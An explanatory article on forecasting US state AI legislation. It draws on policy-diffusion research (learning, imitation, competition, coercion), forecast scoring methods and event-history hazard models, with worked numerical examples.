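# Forecasting AI legislation from how earlier technology laws spread

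## What a forecast of legislation has to predict

Forecasting AI legislation means predicting which governments will pass AI laws, when they will pass them and what the laws will require. In the United States, most of the evidence comes from state legislatures because Congress has yet to pass a broad AI law. State lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 144 of them, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a year-end review by MultiState, which tracks bills for clients. By early summer 2026, lawmakers in 45 states had introduced more than 1,500, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026) counted 109 new AI laws in 29 states by 1 July.

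The idea of predicting such laws comes from watching earlier ones spread. In 2002 California passed the first breach notification law, which requires organisations to tell people when their personal data has leaked, and by 2018 every other state had one. Policy diffusion happens when other governments' earlier choices influence a government's choice of policy. If two states pass the same law for unrelated reasons, no diffusion has taken place.

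### From introduction to signature

New York's RAISE Act followed the usual path of a bill. It is a frontier developer law, meaning a statute that places safety, transparency or incident-reporting duties on makers of the most capable AI models. Members introduced matching bills in the Assembly and Senate in March 2025. In New York, as elsewhere, a new bill goes first to one or more standing committees, small groups of members under a chair from the majority party. The committee can amend the bill, recommend it to the full chamber or take no action. A bill that gets past the committee may reach the floor, where the whole chamber debates it and votes. The second chamber then repeats these steps, and once both chambers agree on a single text, the governor signs or vetoes it. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act by June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after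 negotiations over its wording.

Most state bills never reach a governor. *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) tracked how far about a million of them went. On average across the states, 41% reached the floor of their first chamber, and most of the rest stopped in committee. The share reaching the floor varied widely, from under 15% in New Jersey and Massachusetts to 75% in Colorado and Arkansas.

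The share of bills that become law is hard to pin down. Eidelman and colleagues put it at over 30%, while MultiState's running tracker, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, puts it below 15%. Part of the gap may come from what each counts. The higher figure refers to "pieces of legislation", and the same dataset includes resolutions, such as commemorations and appointments, about three quarters of which reach the floor. MultiState's numbers give 12% for AI bills in 2025.

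The governor is a smaller obstacle to a bill than the committee, but still a real one. Botero (2025) reports in *California 2025 legislative wrap-up* that the state's lawmakers introduced at least 33 bills on privacy and AI that year and passed 16. Governor Gavin Newsom signed 11 of those and vetoed 5.

### Sessions, carry-over and second attempts

A session is the period during which a legislature can enact laws. Most states run two-year sessions that open in odd-numbered years, but they differ on whether unfinished bills carry over to the second year. Of the 44 states that entered the second year of a session in 2026, MultiState lists 23 that allow carryover. In the other 21, unfinished bills died at the end of 2025 and sponsors had to reintroduce them. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they could not pass an AI law in 2026 unless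 the governor called a special session.

An adoption is a state or country's first enactment of a given type of law. Adoptions cluster in part of the year because most legislatures convene in January and finish by summer. Lawmakers in 19 states had filed more than 150 AI bills by 13 January 2026, according to LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026). By 20 March there were over 800 bills in 44 states and the District of Columbia, according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), which cites the NCSL, the national association of state legislatures. Laws follow a few months after the bills. Of the 159 AI laws that Babwah Brennen counts for 2025, states had enacted 121 by 1 July. California is the large exception, because its signing deadline in 2025 was 12 October. A forecast that spreads adoptions evenly over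 twelve months will therefore be too high for January and too low for May.

The legislative calendar also limits how many states can pass a law in a given year. On 1 July 2026, 21 states had enacted no AI law that year, and only 10 of them were still in session. Barring special sessions, at most 39 states could enact an AI law in 2026, compared with the 46 that did in 2025. Babwah Brennen suggests that the threat of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, may have held some states back. That may be right, but four legislatures also had no regular session in 2026, which probably explains some of the drop.

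A bill that fails in one session often passes in a later one in narrower form. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, a broad bill on frontier models, in 2024 and signed SB 53, a lighter bill on the same subject, a year later (MultiState, *2025 Enacted AI Laws*, 2025). Connecticut's legislature passed a narrowed AI bill in 2026 after two earlier attempts had failed. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, describes a general pattern in which governors vetoed or otherwise derailed wide-ranging bills and lawmakers came back with more targeted ones. A forecaster who codes SB 1047 as a failure and SB 53 as an unrelated success will misjudge the chance that the next vetoed bill leads to a law.

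### Four forecasts about one law

Suppose that in October 2025, just after California enacted SB 53, someone made four forecasts about New York's RAISE Act and similar laws: Hochul would sign the bill, New York would be the next state after California to adopt a frontier developer law, five states would have such a law by the end of October 2026, and New York's law would keep the text the legislature passed in June.

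The first forecast, about passage, came true. The second, about which state would adopt next, also came true, but it could easily have failed even with the first one correct if another state had moved faster. The third was wrong. *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026 by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, lists three states: California, New York and Illinois. That count depends on which laws are considered to regulate frontier developers. Engine says Connecticut's new law does, whereas Babwah Brennen says it includes only one narrow part of the California and New York model, protection for whistleblowers.

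The fourth forecast, about content, was also wrong. Hochul signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, as the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) notes. According to AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026), she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they narrowed the definition of a large frontier developer with a $500 million revenue threshold. Engine says the amended version closely follows SB 53. A company that had prepared for the June text would have been right that the act would pass but wrong about what it would require.

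In 2024 Colorado enacted a high-risk AI law, which places duties on AI used in consequential decisions such as hiring, lending or housing. The legislature delayed the law and then, in May 2026, repealed and replaced it before it had taken effect. Before the outcome is known, a forecaster also has to decide whether Colorado still counts as an adopter, because otherwise the forecast cannot be scored.

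Predicting whether each bill will pass also differs from predicting how many will pass. If thirty states each consider a bill with a 10% chance of passing, "no" is the best guess for every bill, but the expected number of laws is three. If the bills are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Under diffusion they are not independent, because one state's adoption raises or lowers the odds elsewhere, so the actual total can vary more widely around three than it would if they were.

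### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of yes-or-no forecasts that turn out right, but it misleads when the event is rare. An event's base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which it happened. VCU RISE, a research institute at Virginia Commonwealth University, found that New York approved 3 of the 128 AI bills proposed there between 2019 and 2024, a base rate of 2.3%, while Utah approved 89% of a far shorter list.

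If 25 of 1,000 bills become law, the base rate is 2.5%. A forecaster who predicts that every bill will fail is 97.5% accurate, but his forecast is useless because it identifies none of the laws. A second forecaster predicts that 60 bills will pass, and 20 of them do. She misses five laws and raises 40 false alarms, so she is only 95.5% accurate, but anyone with a stake in the outcome would prefer her forecast.

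Balanced accuracy corrects this by averaging the forecaster's accuracy on enacted bills with their accuracy on failed bills. The man who always says "no" scores 0% on enacted bills and 100% on failed bills, for an average of 50%. The woman scores 80% and 96%, for an average of 88%.

Forecasts are more useful as probabilities, which need different scoring methods. Here *p* is the probability given to a bill, and *y* is 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it fails.

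- The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)². Zero is perfect.
- Log loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Zero is again perfect, and the penalty grows without limit as a forecaster becomes certain of the wrong thing.
- The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen enacted bill received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

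In a hypothetical example, three forecasters predict whether each of five bills, A to E, will pass, and only A does. The first gives every bill a 20% chance. The second gives A 60%, B 70% and the other three 10% each. The third gives the same chances as the second, except that B gets 99%. For the two kinds of accuracy, any chance above 50% counts as a prediction that the bill will pass.

| Score | 20% for every bill | A 60%, B 70%, rest 10% | A 60%, B 99%, rest 10% |
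| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.160 | 0.136 | 0.234 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.09 |

All three have the same accuracy. AUROC distinguishes the first from the others but doesn't reflect the third's overconfidence, because raising B from 70% to 99% doesn't change the ranking. Only the Brier score and log loss penalize that overconfidence, and log loss penalizes it more heavily.

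Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the bills that a forecaster puts at 10% should pass. A forecaster who gives each of five bills a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated if one passes, even with no idea which one it will be. Calibration is therefore useful only if the forecaster can also tell which bills are more likely to pass. Checking calibration also takes many cases. There are thousands of bills, but only three frontier developer laws, which is far too few to show whether someone's 30% forecasts about the next adopter come true 30% of the time.

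These scores suit yes-or-no questions. A forecast of the number of adopters is better stated as a range with a probability, such as "between two and six, with 80% confidence". Over many such forecasts, about 80% of the ranges should contain the true number. Forecasts of a law's content have no single standard score. A forecaster can break the content into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the law will require outside audits, or compare a predicted text with the final one.

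### What counts as an AI bill

Calculating a base rate requires a list of bills, and the people who keep such lists include different bills. For 2025, *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the number of new laws at roughly 100, while *The State of State AI* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, puts it at 20.

| Count for 2025 | Bills introduced | Laws | What it covers |
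| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Babwah Brennen | not given | 159 | AI laws, with 37 data centre laws counted separately |
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | anything AI-related, broadly defined |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | over 1,000 | roughly 100 | AI-related bills |
| FPF | 210 | 20, including bills passed but not yet signed | bills that could affect private-sector AI |

MultiState's definition includes study committees, budget items, self-driving vehicles and facial recognition. Its breakdown of the 144 laws explains most of the spread in the counts. Of these laws, 27 contained no mandate, 22 bound only public bodies, and 67, nearly half, dealt with deepfakes. The remaining 28 placed specific mandates on private developers or deployers of AI. The law-firm updates on LexBlog (2026) leave out deepfakes, government use, insurance, education and several other subjects, so they start from a much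 smaller pool. FPF's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) excludes hundreds of bills that mention AI in passing, update criminal codes, support workforce training or create task forces. Even the term "private-sector" has no settled meaning. According to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), the NCSL counted 589 such bills in 2025, nearly three times FPF's figure.

Keyword searches still require judgement about which bills to include. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, searched state and federal bills for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "facial recognition". They kept only bills that had a core phrase or enough matches for their length, which was meant to screen out cases like an Arizona bill on pornography that mentions facial recognition once. They also dropped about 89 budget bills. This left 1,804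 bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, and roughly 30% of those were still about setting up task forces. The count for a single state also depends on what counts as an AI bill. CAID (2026), which tracks Colorado, lists 108 AI-related bills there but only 38 with AI as their main subject.

Trackers differ less on the share of AI bills enacted than on the number of bills they count. MultiState's figures give an enactment rate of 12% and FPF's give 9.5%, although one list is almost six times as long as the other. VCU RISE, working from NCSL data for 2019 to 2024, found 16%. A forecaster can use about one in ten as a first guess at the chance that a randomly chosen AI bill will be enacted, keeping in mind that many of the bills that pass concern deepfakes.

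Totals from different lists are poor evidence of a trend. MultiState's 1,208 bills for 2025 and Engine's 1,500 for 2026 suggest rapid growth, but some of the difference may come from how each list defines the bills it counts. Babwah Brennen's counts, which use one method for both years, suggest a slight fall in laws, from 121 by 1 July 2025 to 109 by 1 July 2026. California had enacted none by 1 July 2026. Jones (2026), writing for a technology trade association in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, reports that the state has since passed several laws on chatbots and digital replicas, so the gap between the two years may have narrowed by the end of the year.

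## Why laws spread: learning, competition, imitation, coercion and shared causes

Suppose two states pass similar AI laws three months apart. Lawmakers in the second state may have copied the first, or lawmakers in both may have reacted to the same news story. The adoption dates would look the same in either case, but the two explanations lead to different forecasts of which states will act next and when states will stop passing such laws.

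Walker (1969), in *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*, compared how early each state adopted new programmes. While supervising interns in Michigan's capital, he had noticed that lawmakers often asked agency officials whether other states offered a precedent (Baumgartner 2006). According to Wikisum's *Walker*, a set of graduate students' notes on the article, he concluded that a few leading states watch and compete with one another, and that the rest take their cues from the leader in their region. Later researchers distinguished between the several things that taking a cue can mean.

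### Four mechanisms

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguish learning, imitation, competition and coercion. Learning means adopting a law because it worked elsewhere. Lawmakers may ask whether it achieved its purpose, or only whether it was popular and lasted.

Imitation means adopting a law to resemble the government that already has it, whereas learning means judging the policy by its effects. Shipan and Volden compare learning to a child avoiding a hot burner after seeing someone else touch it, and imitation to a child jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would have happened if the first law had visibly failed, since a learner would have dropped the idea but an imitator might have gone ahead.

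In 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell attributed such copying to uncertainty. When the people running an organisation are unsure what to aim for or how to get there, they model it on organisations that seem more legitimate or successful. As an example, Walker cites earlier scholars who complained that dry, thinly populated western states blindly copied forms of local government from the crowded East, where conditions were nothing like those on the Great Plains.

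Lawmakers respond to competition when they adopt, avoid or change a law because businesses, residents or money might move. A city council may be sure that a restaurant smoking ban improves health and still hold off because diners can drive to the next town. Competition can also speed up adoption, because a state gains by matching its neighbours if companies want one set of rules everywhere. This may be part of why New York's amended RAISE Act ended up so close to California's SB 53. The Brussels effect, in which companies carry European Union rules into other markets, also depends on the cost of complying with several sets of rules.

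Coercion means that a higher level of government uses conditions or penalties to influence lower ones. Congress got states to raise their drinking ages by threatening to withhold highway money. Coercion can also stop laws from passing, most clearly through preemption.

### A test on city smoking laws

Shipan and Volden tested all four mechanisms on local smoking laws. They followed the 675 American cities with at least 50,000 residents from 1975 to 2000 and studied laws that limited smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to tobacco. For each kind of law, they recorded every year whether each city adopted one, and stopped tracking the city once it had. About 1.5% of these observations were adoptions. They used event history analysis, a regression that estimates the yearly chance of adoption among governments that have not yet adopted. They controlled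 for income, education, smoking rates, lobbying and other factors, to avoid mistaking similar cities acting alike for cities influencing one another.

A council's motives can't be observed directly, so the study used a proxy for each mechanism. The table shows how each mechanism changed the odds of adoption, first when it was the only one in the model and then when all four were included. Most of the figures in the last column are Shipan and Volden's coefficients converted to percentages.

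| Mechanism | Stand-in | Change in odds, alone | Change in odds, all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning | Other cities' laws cover 10 percentage points more of the state's population | +49% | +38% |
| Competition | One standard deviation more people in nearby cities without the law, relative to the city's own population | −33% | −26% |
| Imitation | The nearest bigger city in the state has the law | roughly triple | +58% |
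| Coercion | The state has a similar law | −26% | −29% |
| Coercion | The state preempts local laws | −94% | −94% |

The imitation effect shrinks most in the combined model. Much of what had looked like imitation was learning from other cities, including the bigger neighbour.

Shipan and Volden's second test checked how long each effect lasted. An imitator should act quickly or lose interest, whereas evidence that a law works stays useful for years. When they replaced each stand-in with its value from two years earlier, the imitation coefficient fell by nearly half, while the learning and competition coefficients fell by less than a quarter. This supports reading the bigger-city effect as imitation, because if the nearest bigger city had simply been a good place to learn from, its effect should have lasted as long as the others.

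The influence of a bigger neighbour's law shrank as city size grew. Such a law raised the odds of adoption by 59% in a city of 50,000 and by 34% in a city of 500,000, and had no effect at about 1.2 million. Learning increased with size, as larger cities responded more to laws elsewhere in the state. Shipan and Volden suggest this is because large cities have more professional governments. In earlier work they had found that more professional state governments also learned better from local laws. By that logic, California's full-time legislature would be more likely to study an AI law and a small part-time legislature more likely to copy one, though a study of city smoking rules can't establish that.

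The learning measure is the weakest part of the design because it captures only the opportunity to learn. Shipan and Volden accept that this is a fair substitute for learning itself only because smoking laws turned out well and cities seldom repealed them. The measure would work badly for Colorado's high-risk AI law, which the legislature replaced before it took effect, so lawmakers elsewhere could learn about the fight over the law but not about its results. More generally, Gilardi (2010) found that the evidence in this field usually could not convincingly separate competition, learning and imitation.

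Preemption had by far the largest effect, but the prospect of it can lead to more lawmaking. Shipan and Volden cite North Carolina, where the legislature preempted local smoking rules but exempted any passed within a three-month window. Localities passed 89 in that window, compared with 16 in all the time before. Babwah Brennen thinks the threat of federal preemption may have held some states back in 2026, but that threat could have caused a rush to legislate if existing laws were going to be spared.

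### When nobody copied anybody

In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton objected to a comparison of marriage customs across many societies. Some of the societies might have copied their customs from others, so they could not count as independent cases. Political scientists still call this difficulty Galton's problem, and Meseguer and Gilardi (2009) date the study of policy diffusion back to at least 1889. Researchers will miss copying if they assume that governments act independently, but if they look for it, they may mistake independent decisions for copying.

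The second mistake is easy to make because adoptions can follow the same pattern whether states act independently or each new law encourages the next. In a hypothetical group of 50 states that ignore one another, a series of AI scandals raises each state's hazard, the probability that a state without the law adopts it in the current year, from 2% to 6% to 15% and then to 25%, where it stays. The expected number of adoptions is about 1 in the first year, followed by 3, 7, 10, 7 and 6. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then slows as fewer states remain without the law. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) reaches a similar result by comparing a mathematical model in which governments learn only from their own experience with one in which they learn from one another's experiments. The two versions look so alike that much of the accepted evidence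 for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

Gray (1973), in *Innovation in the States*, had tried to detect influence from the shape of the curve. She took twelve laws on education, welfare and civil rights and assumed that new adoptions come from contact between states that have a law and states that might still adopt it:

ΔA = bA(L − A)

Here A is the share of states that have already adopted the law, ΔA is the share that adopts next, L is the largest share that will ever adopt, and b is the strength of the influence. If b is 0.4 and L is 1, meaning every state could eventually adopt, then 3.6% of states adopt next when 10% already have, 10% when half have, and 3.6% again when 90% have.

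The model fitted well, explaining at least 93% of the variance for every law. But a simpler version without the interaction between adopters and non-adopters fitted almost as well. The interaction added most for old-age assistance, where it raised the variance explained from 96.96% to 97.72%. The improvement was statistically significant for six of the twelve laws, and for none of the three on civil rights. Gray also noted that an S-shaped curve can arise without states influencing one another. If many small, unrelated causes determine when each state acts, the adoption dates will follow a bell curve and the running total will form an S-shaped curve.

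Her data also weaken the idea that some states are permanent leaders. States that adopted one civil rights law early tended to adopt the others early, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, but the average for education laws was only 0.17. A general reputation for going first may not carry over to AI, so a forecaster who expects other states to imitate California should base that expectation on how they have responded to its technology laws.

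The interaction model could not explain how one of the twelve laws spread. That law, mothers' aid, gave money to poor mothers so that they could raise their children at home. Eighteen states adopted it in 1913, only the second year of its spread. Gray found that in the last election for governor before 1913, the Progressive Party had averaged 15.2% of the vote in those states and 6.5% in the later adopters. A White House conference had already promoted home care for such children in 1909. A national movement that was strong in many states at once explains the burst better than contact between neighbours does.

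A lobby can have the same effect and produce matching texts. Fair trade laws let manufacturers set minimum retail prices, and Walker notes that seventeen states copied Arkansas's version, either word for word or with minor changes. Arkansas had itself reproduced a model from the National Association of Retail Druggists. Druggists in the other states may have wanted the law even if Arkansas had never passed it, so the similarity may reflect lobbying rather than imitation of Arkansas.

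Political parties are a third shared cause, and lately a strong one. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, examined 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. Throughout that period, states were more likely to adopt a policy if nearby states had, but DellaVigna and Kim warn that this could reflect learning, common demand or a shared lobbyist. Since 2000 the best predictor has been adoption by states under the same party's control. To test whether like-minded voters explained this, they added measures of voters' views and of migration between states. The party coefficient fell only from 0.58 to 0.55, while geography and demographics lost over a third of their explanatory power. They take this as a sign that the pressure comes from the party, not from voters. The result doesn't show whether lawmakers copy party colleagues in other states or whether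 both follow the same national programme.

### Timing and content

The mechanisms leave different traces because they depend on different information. Lawmakers who learn from a law's results have to wait until it has taken effect and someone has measured what happened, and they will then want to fix whatever went wrong. Lawmakers who imitate have no reason to wait and little reason to redraft. Those who compete respond to their rivals' current terms, so they may delay until a neighbour acts, undercut it, or match it. Coercion gives every state the same deadline. A shared cause such as a scandal also reaches every state at once, but it doesn't supply a legal text for them to adopt.

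| Cause | Predicted timing | Predicted content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning | A delay while the first law takes effect, then adoptions over several years | Amended versions that keep what worked |
| Imitation | Soon after a leader acts, then fading | Close copies, including details that don't suit the copier |
| Competition | Delay until rivals act, or quick matching where companies want uniform rules | Weaker or stronger terms than rivals where business can move, similar terms where uniformity pays |
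| Coercion | Many adoptions at once near a deadline, or a sudden halt under preemption | What the condition requires and little more |
| Shared event | A burst that begins with the event and not with the first law | Varied texts on the same subject |
| Shared lobby or party | A burst when the group campaigns or the party takes power | Matching texts that go back to the group's draft |

Each of these tendencies has exceptions. Lawmakers can learn quickly if they only want to know whether a bill can pass and who will oppose it, because both are public on the day the first state enacts it. A quick second adoption therefore doesn't prove imitation.

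Coercion does not always make states adopt a law at the same time either. Gray's figures on merit systems, under which states hired welfare staff on merit, fit the prediction of simultaneous adoption fairly well. Nine states had one before the Social Security Act of 1935, another 32 adopted one after it passed, and the last seven followed when the federal board made it compulsory. Federal money that states are free to refuse has had less consistent results. DellaVigna and Kim report that 26 states joined Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor people, within a year of its start in 1966, and nearly all had joined within four. When the Affordable Care Act later offered to pay almost the whole cost of expanding Medicaid, states split along party lines, even though the Republican states that held out had more people who stood to benefit. A federal grant tied to AI rules might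 split states in the same way.

### Six chatbot laws in one spring

The following hypothetical case could fit almost any row of the table. In January, newspapers report that a companion chatbot, a program designed to act as a friend or partner, encouraged a teenager to hurt himself. In April, State A enacts a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine and to refer users in crisis to human help. By the end of June, five more states have similar laws.

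Learning from results is the easiest explanation to reject, because State A's law is at most three months old and may not be in force. Lawmakers elsewhere could still have learned that it passed without much opposition. Coercion is also easy to check, since a federal condition or threat would be on the public record. Competition seems a weak explanation if the laws cover any company that serves a state's residents, because a developer could not avoid them by moving its offices. It might still have shaped the texts if companies threatened to withdraw their products or asked for matching rules.

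That leaves imitation, quick political learning and the shared shock. The legislative calendar explains some of the clustering, since a story that breaks in January tends to produce laws in the spring whatever the mechanism, so filing dates are more informative than enactment dates. If legislators in all five states introduced their bills before April, State A's enactment can't have prompted them, though it may have helped them through committee. If the bills appeared only after April, and mostly in states that often follow State A, influence becomes more likely.

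The wording of the bills is the best evidence. Suppose a committee in State A added a rule that the chatbot must remind users every two hours that it is not human. If four of the other five laws contain the same two-hour rule, their drafters probably worked from State A's enacted text, since neither the news story nor the original bill had it. If all six laws share phrases from an advocacy group's model bill and none of the other five has the two-hour rule, the group is the more likely source. If the six texts have little in common beyond their subject, the news story is probably enough to explain them.

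Committee records can also help distinguish learning from imitation. Testimony about what happened under State A's law is evidence of learning, while a sponsor's argument that mentions only the need to keep up with State A suggests imitation. But sponsors have reasons to present copying as careful study, so the texts and dates deserve more weight than the speeches.

Both explanations may well be partly right. The story could explain why six legislatures acted in the same spring, and they could have taken their wording from State A's statute. A forecaster would then do best to predict the number of new laws from public attention to chatbot harms and their content from State A's text.

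### When a forecaster needs to know the mechanism

The mechanism often makes no difference to a short-range forecast in stable conditions. DellaVigna and Kim point out that their estimates can help predict future adoptions even if they are purely descriptive. If states under the same party have followed one another for twenty years, the next adopter will probably be another state under that party, whether its lawmakers study other states' laws or listen to the same lobbyists. A forecaster also doesn't need to know the mechanism before setting a wide range for the number of adopters, because shared shocks make states move together just as copying does.

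The mechanism affects the forecast once circumstances change. Suppose a court strikes down State A's chatbot law in July. Lawmakers who were learning from it should pause or redraft around the legal defect. If a lobby was behind the laws, it may issue a new model bill, and the pending bills would then change together. If the news story was the cause, states whose bills don't draw on State A's text may carry on. If the law instead survives but a year passes without another widely reported case, a forecaster who thinks the news story caused the laws would expect few new ones. A forecaster who thinks states learn from each other might expect more, because evidence about the first six laws would only then be coming in.

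Mothers' aid laws show how choosing the wrong model can produce a bad estimate. Gray fitted her interaction model to the whole record from 1911 to 1937, including the burst of adoptions in 1913. She got a ceiling of 77% of the states, or about 37, but all 48 adopted the law.

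## Which state adopts next: hazard models and networks of influence

Gray's curve treats states as interchangeable, so a forecaster can use it to estimate how many states will adopt a law, but not which state will act next. Predicting the next adopter requires comparing the states that adopted a law in a given year with those that could have but didn't. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, showed how to do this with event history analysis. Earlier researchers had usually tested a state's own traits and its neighbours' influence separately. Berry and Berry put both in one model, as Shipan and Volden later did for city smoking laws.

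### The state-year table

New Hampshire started the first modern state lottery in 1964, and by 1986 another 26 states had one. Berry and Berry built a table with one row for each mainland state in each year. The last column holds a 1 in the year a state adopts a lottery and a 0 in every earlier year. The state then drops out of the table, since only a state without a lottery can adopt its first. The rows below follow from their lists of adoption dates and borders.

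| State | Year | Neighbours that already had a lottery | Adopted this year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Hampshire | 1964 | 0 | 1 |
| New York | 1966 | 0 | 0 |
| New York | 1967 | 0 | 1 |
| New Jersey | 1967 | 0 | 0 |
| New Jersey | 1968 | 1 | 0 |
| New Jersey | 1971 | 1 | 1 |
| Vermont | 1977 | 3 | 0 |
| Vermont | 1978 | 3 | 1 |
| Texas | 1986 | 0 | 0 |

Vermont contributes fifteen rows and New Hampshire only one. The main model used 857 rows, of which about 3% were adoptions.

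Other columns recorded the state's finances, income per person, the share of residents in fundamentalist churches, whether one party controlled the government, and how soon the next election for governor was. Berry and Berry used the previous year's finances and income because a new lottery brings in money, which could otherwise be mistaken for a cause of the lottery's adoption.

States were more likely to adopt a lottery in election years, if they were richer, and if more of their neighbours already had one. They were less likely to adopt one if fundamentalist churches were strong there. Weak state finances also seemed to make adoption more likely, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. One-party control was associated with fewer adoptions, although Berry and Berry had expected it to make adoption easier.

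Berry and Berry then turned the estimates into yearly probabilities. For a state with average income and church membership, poor finances and an election that year, the chance of adopting a lottery was 2.1% if no neighbouring state had one, 6.3% if two did and 30% if six did. In the year after an election, with middling finances, having six neighbours with lotteries raised the chance only from 0.1% to 6.5%. Berry and Berry concluded that neighbours matter most when a state already has its own reasons to act. They may be right, but their model has no term for that interaction. The pattern comes from the curve that converts scores into probabilities, which is almost flat near zero and steeper further up, so every factor in the model would appear to matter more in a state that was already likely to adopt.

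### From a state's traits to a probability

Many later studies use a version called a discrete-time logit, with a term for the passage of time:

ln(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = *a* + *bT* + *cX* + *dN*

Here *h* is the hazard for one state in one year, *T* is the number of years since the first state adopted, *X* is a trait of the state, and *N* is the share of its neighbours that had adopted by the year before. Each additional trait adds a term. The software finds the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that make the recorded ones and zeros most probable. If *z* is the right-hand side, then *h* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

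Berry and Berry's own model was a probit, which uses a slightly different curve. It used the number of neighbours with the law instead of their share, and it had no time term. Without a time term, if interest in a law grows everywhere, adoptions and the number of neighbours with the law both rise, and the model may attribute the whole increase in adoptions to the neighbours.

Suppose someone fitted such a model to frontier developer laws and got the following result. The coefficients are invented.

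*z* = −4 + 0.2*T* + 1.0*D* + 2.0*N*

*D* is 1 if Democrats hold the governorship and both legislative chambers, and 0 otherwise. In this example, a state with *D* = 1 has four neighbours. The forecast begins two years after the first adoption, when one of the neighbours already has the law. A second neighbour adopts it during the first year of the forecast.

| Forecast year | *T* | *N* | *z* | Hazard |
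| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2 | 0.25 | −2.1 | 10.9% |
| Second | 3 | 0.50 | −1.4 | 19.8% |
| Third | 4 | 0.50 | −1.2 | 23.1% |

The chance that the state goes all three years without adopting is 0.891 × 0.802 × 0.769, or about 0.55, so the chance that it adopts within three years is 45%. Adding the hazards would give 54%, which is too high, because the state faces the second year's hazard only if it didn't adopt in the first.

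The second neighbour's adoption is itself a guess. Without it, the hazards would be 10.9%, 13.0% and 15.4%, and the three-year chance would drop to 34%. A forecaster who gives that adoption a 50% chance, and expects no other neighbour to adopt, would put the three-year chance at about 40%. For a real forecast, it is better to simulate all the states together many times, so that each simulated adoption changes the neighbours' hazards the following year.

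Even a good ranking of states leaves a lot of doubt about which will adopt next. Three states have frontier developer laws, which leaves 47. If the most likely of those has a 20% annual hazard and the other 46 have 3% each, the chance that at least one of the 46 adopts within the year is 75%, assuming they act independently. The next adopter will probably be one of the 46, even though the top-ranked state is almost seven times as likely to adopt as any one of them.

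### Many policies at once

A single law can give a researcher at most fifty first adoptions, and usually far fewer. The simplest remedy is a pooled model, which stacks the state-year tables of many policies. Matthews and Boehmke (2026), in *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy*, note that pooling can reveal small but consistent effects that the data on one policy would be too sparse to show. However, a basic pooled model assumes that all the policies spread in the same way, so a neighboring state's lottery has the same estimated effect as a neighboring state's AI law. Multilevel models let the baseline, and if needed the coefficients, differ between policies.

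The largest collection of adoption dates for such work is the State Policy Innovation and Diffusion database. Boehmke, Brockway and colleagues, in *SPID* (2020), describe it as covering 728 policies, coded by topic. They use it to score how readily each state takes up new policies and to map which states tend to follow which. No comparable collection exists for countries or for local governments, according to Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*

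In a dyadic model, each row of data is a pair of states in a given year, and the outcome is whether one of them moved its policy towards the other's. This lets a researcher test whether traits of the pair, such as having the same party in government, are associated with that move. But the outcome doesn't identify which state was the source. If a fourth state enacts a law that three others share, it is recorded as moving towards all three, whichever one its lawmakers used as a model.

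### Inferring who follows whom

In *Persistent Policy Pathways*, a 2014 conference paper that became a journal article in 2015, Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke tried to find those sources from adoption dates alone. They studied 187 policies using NetInf, an algorithm that computer scientists had designed for problems like tracing how a news story moves between websites.

For each policy, the algorithm starts from the dated list of adopters and looks for a tree that could have produced it, with each state taking the policy from an earlier adopter. A single list fits many trees. If Oregon adopts a policy two years after California, it might have been following California, another earlier adopter, or nobody. But if the same happens with dozens of unrelated policies, a link from California to Oregon would explain many adoptions. The algorithm keeps the links that explain the most adoptions across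 all the lists, giving less weight to long gaps between adoptions.

Desmarais and colleagues repeated this for every year from 1960 to 2009, each time using only earlier adoptions. They predicted adoptions best with 300 links, data from the previous 35 years and an assumed average of two years for a policy to pass along a link. They chose these settings by trying many combinations on the same data.

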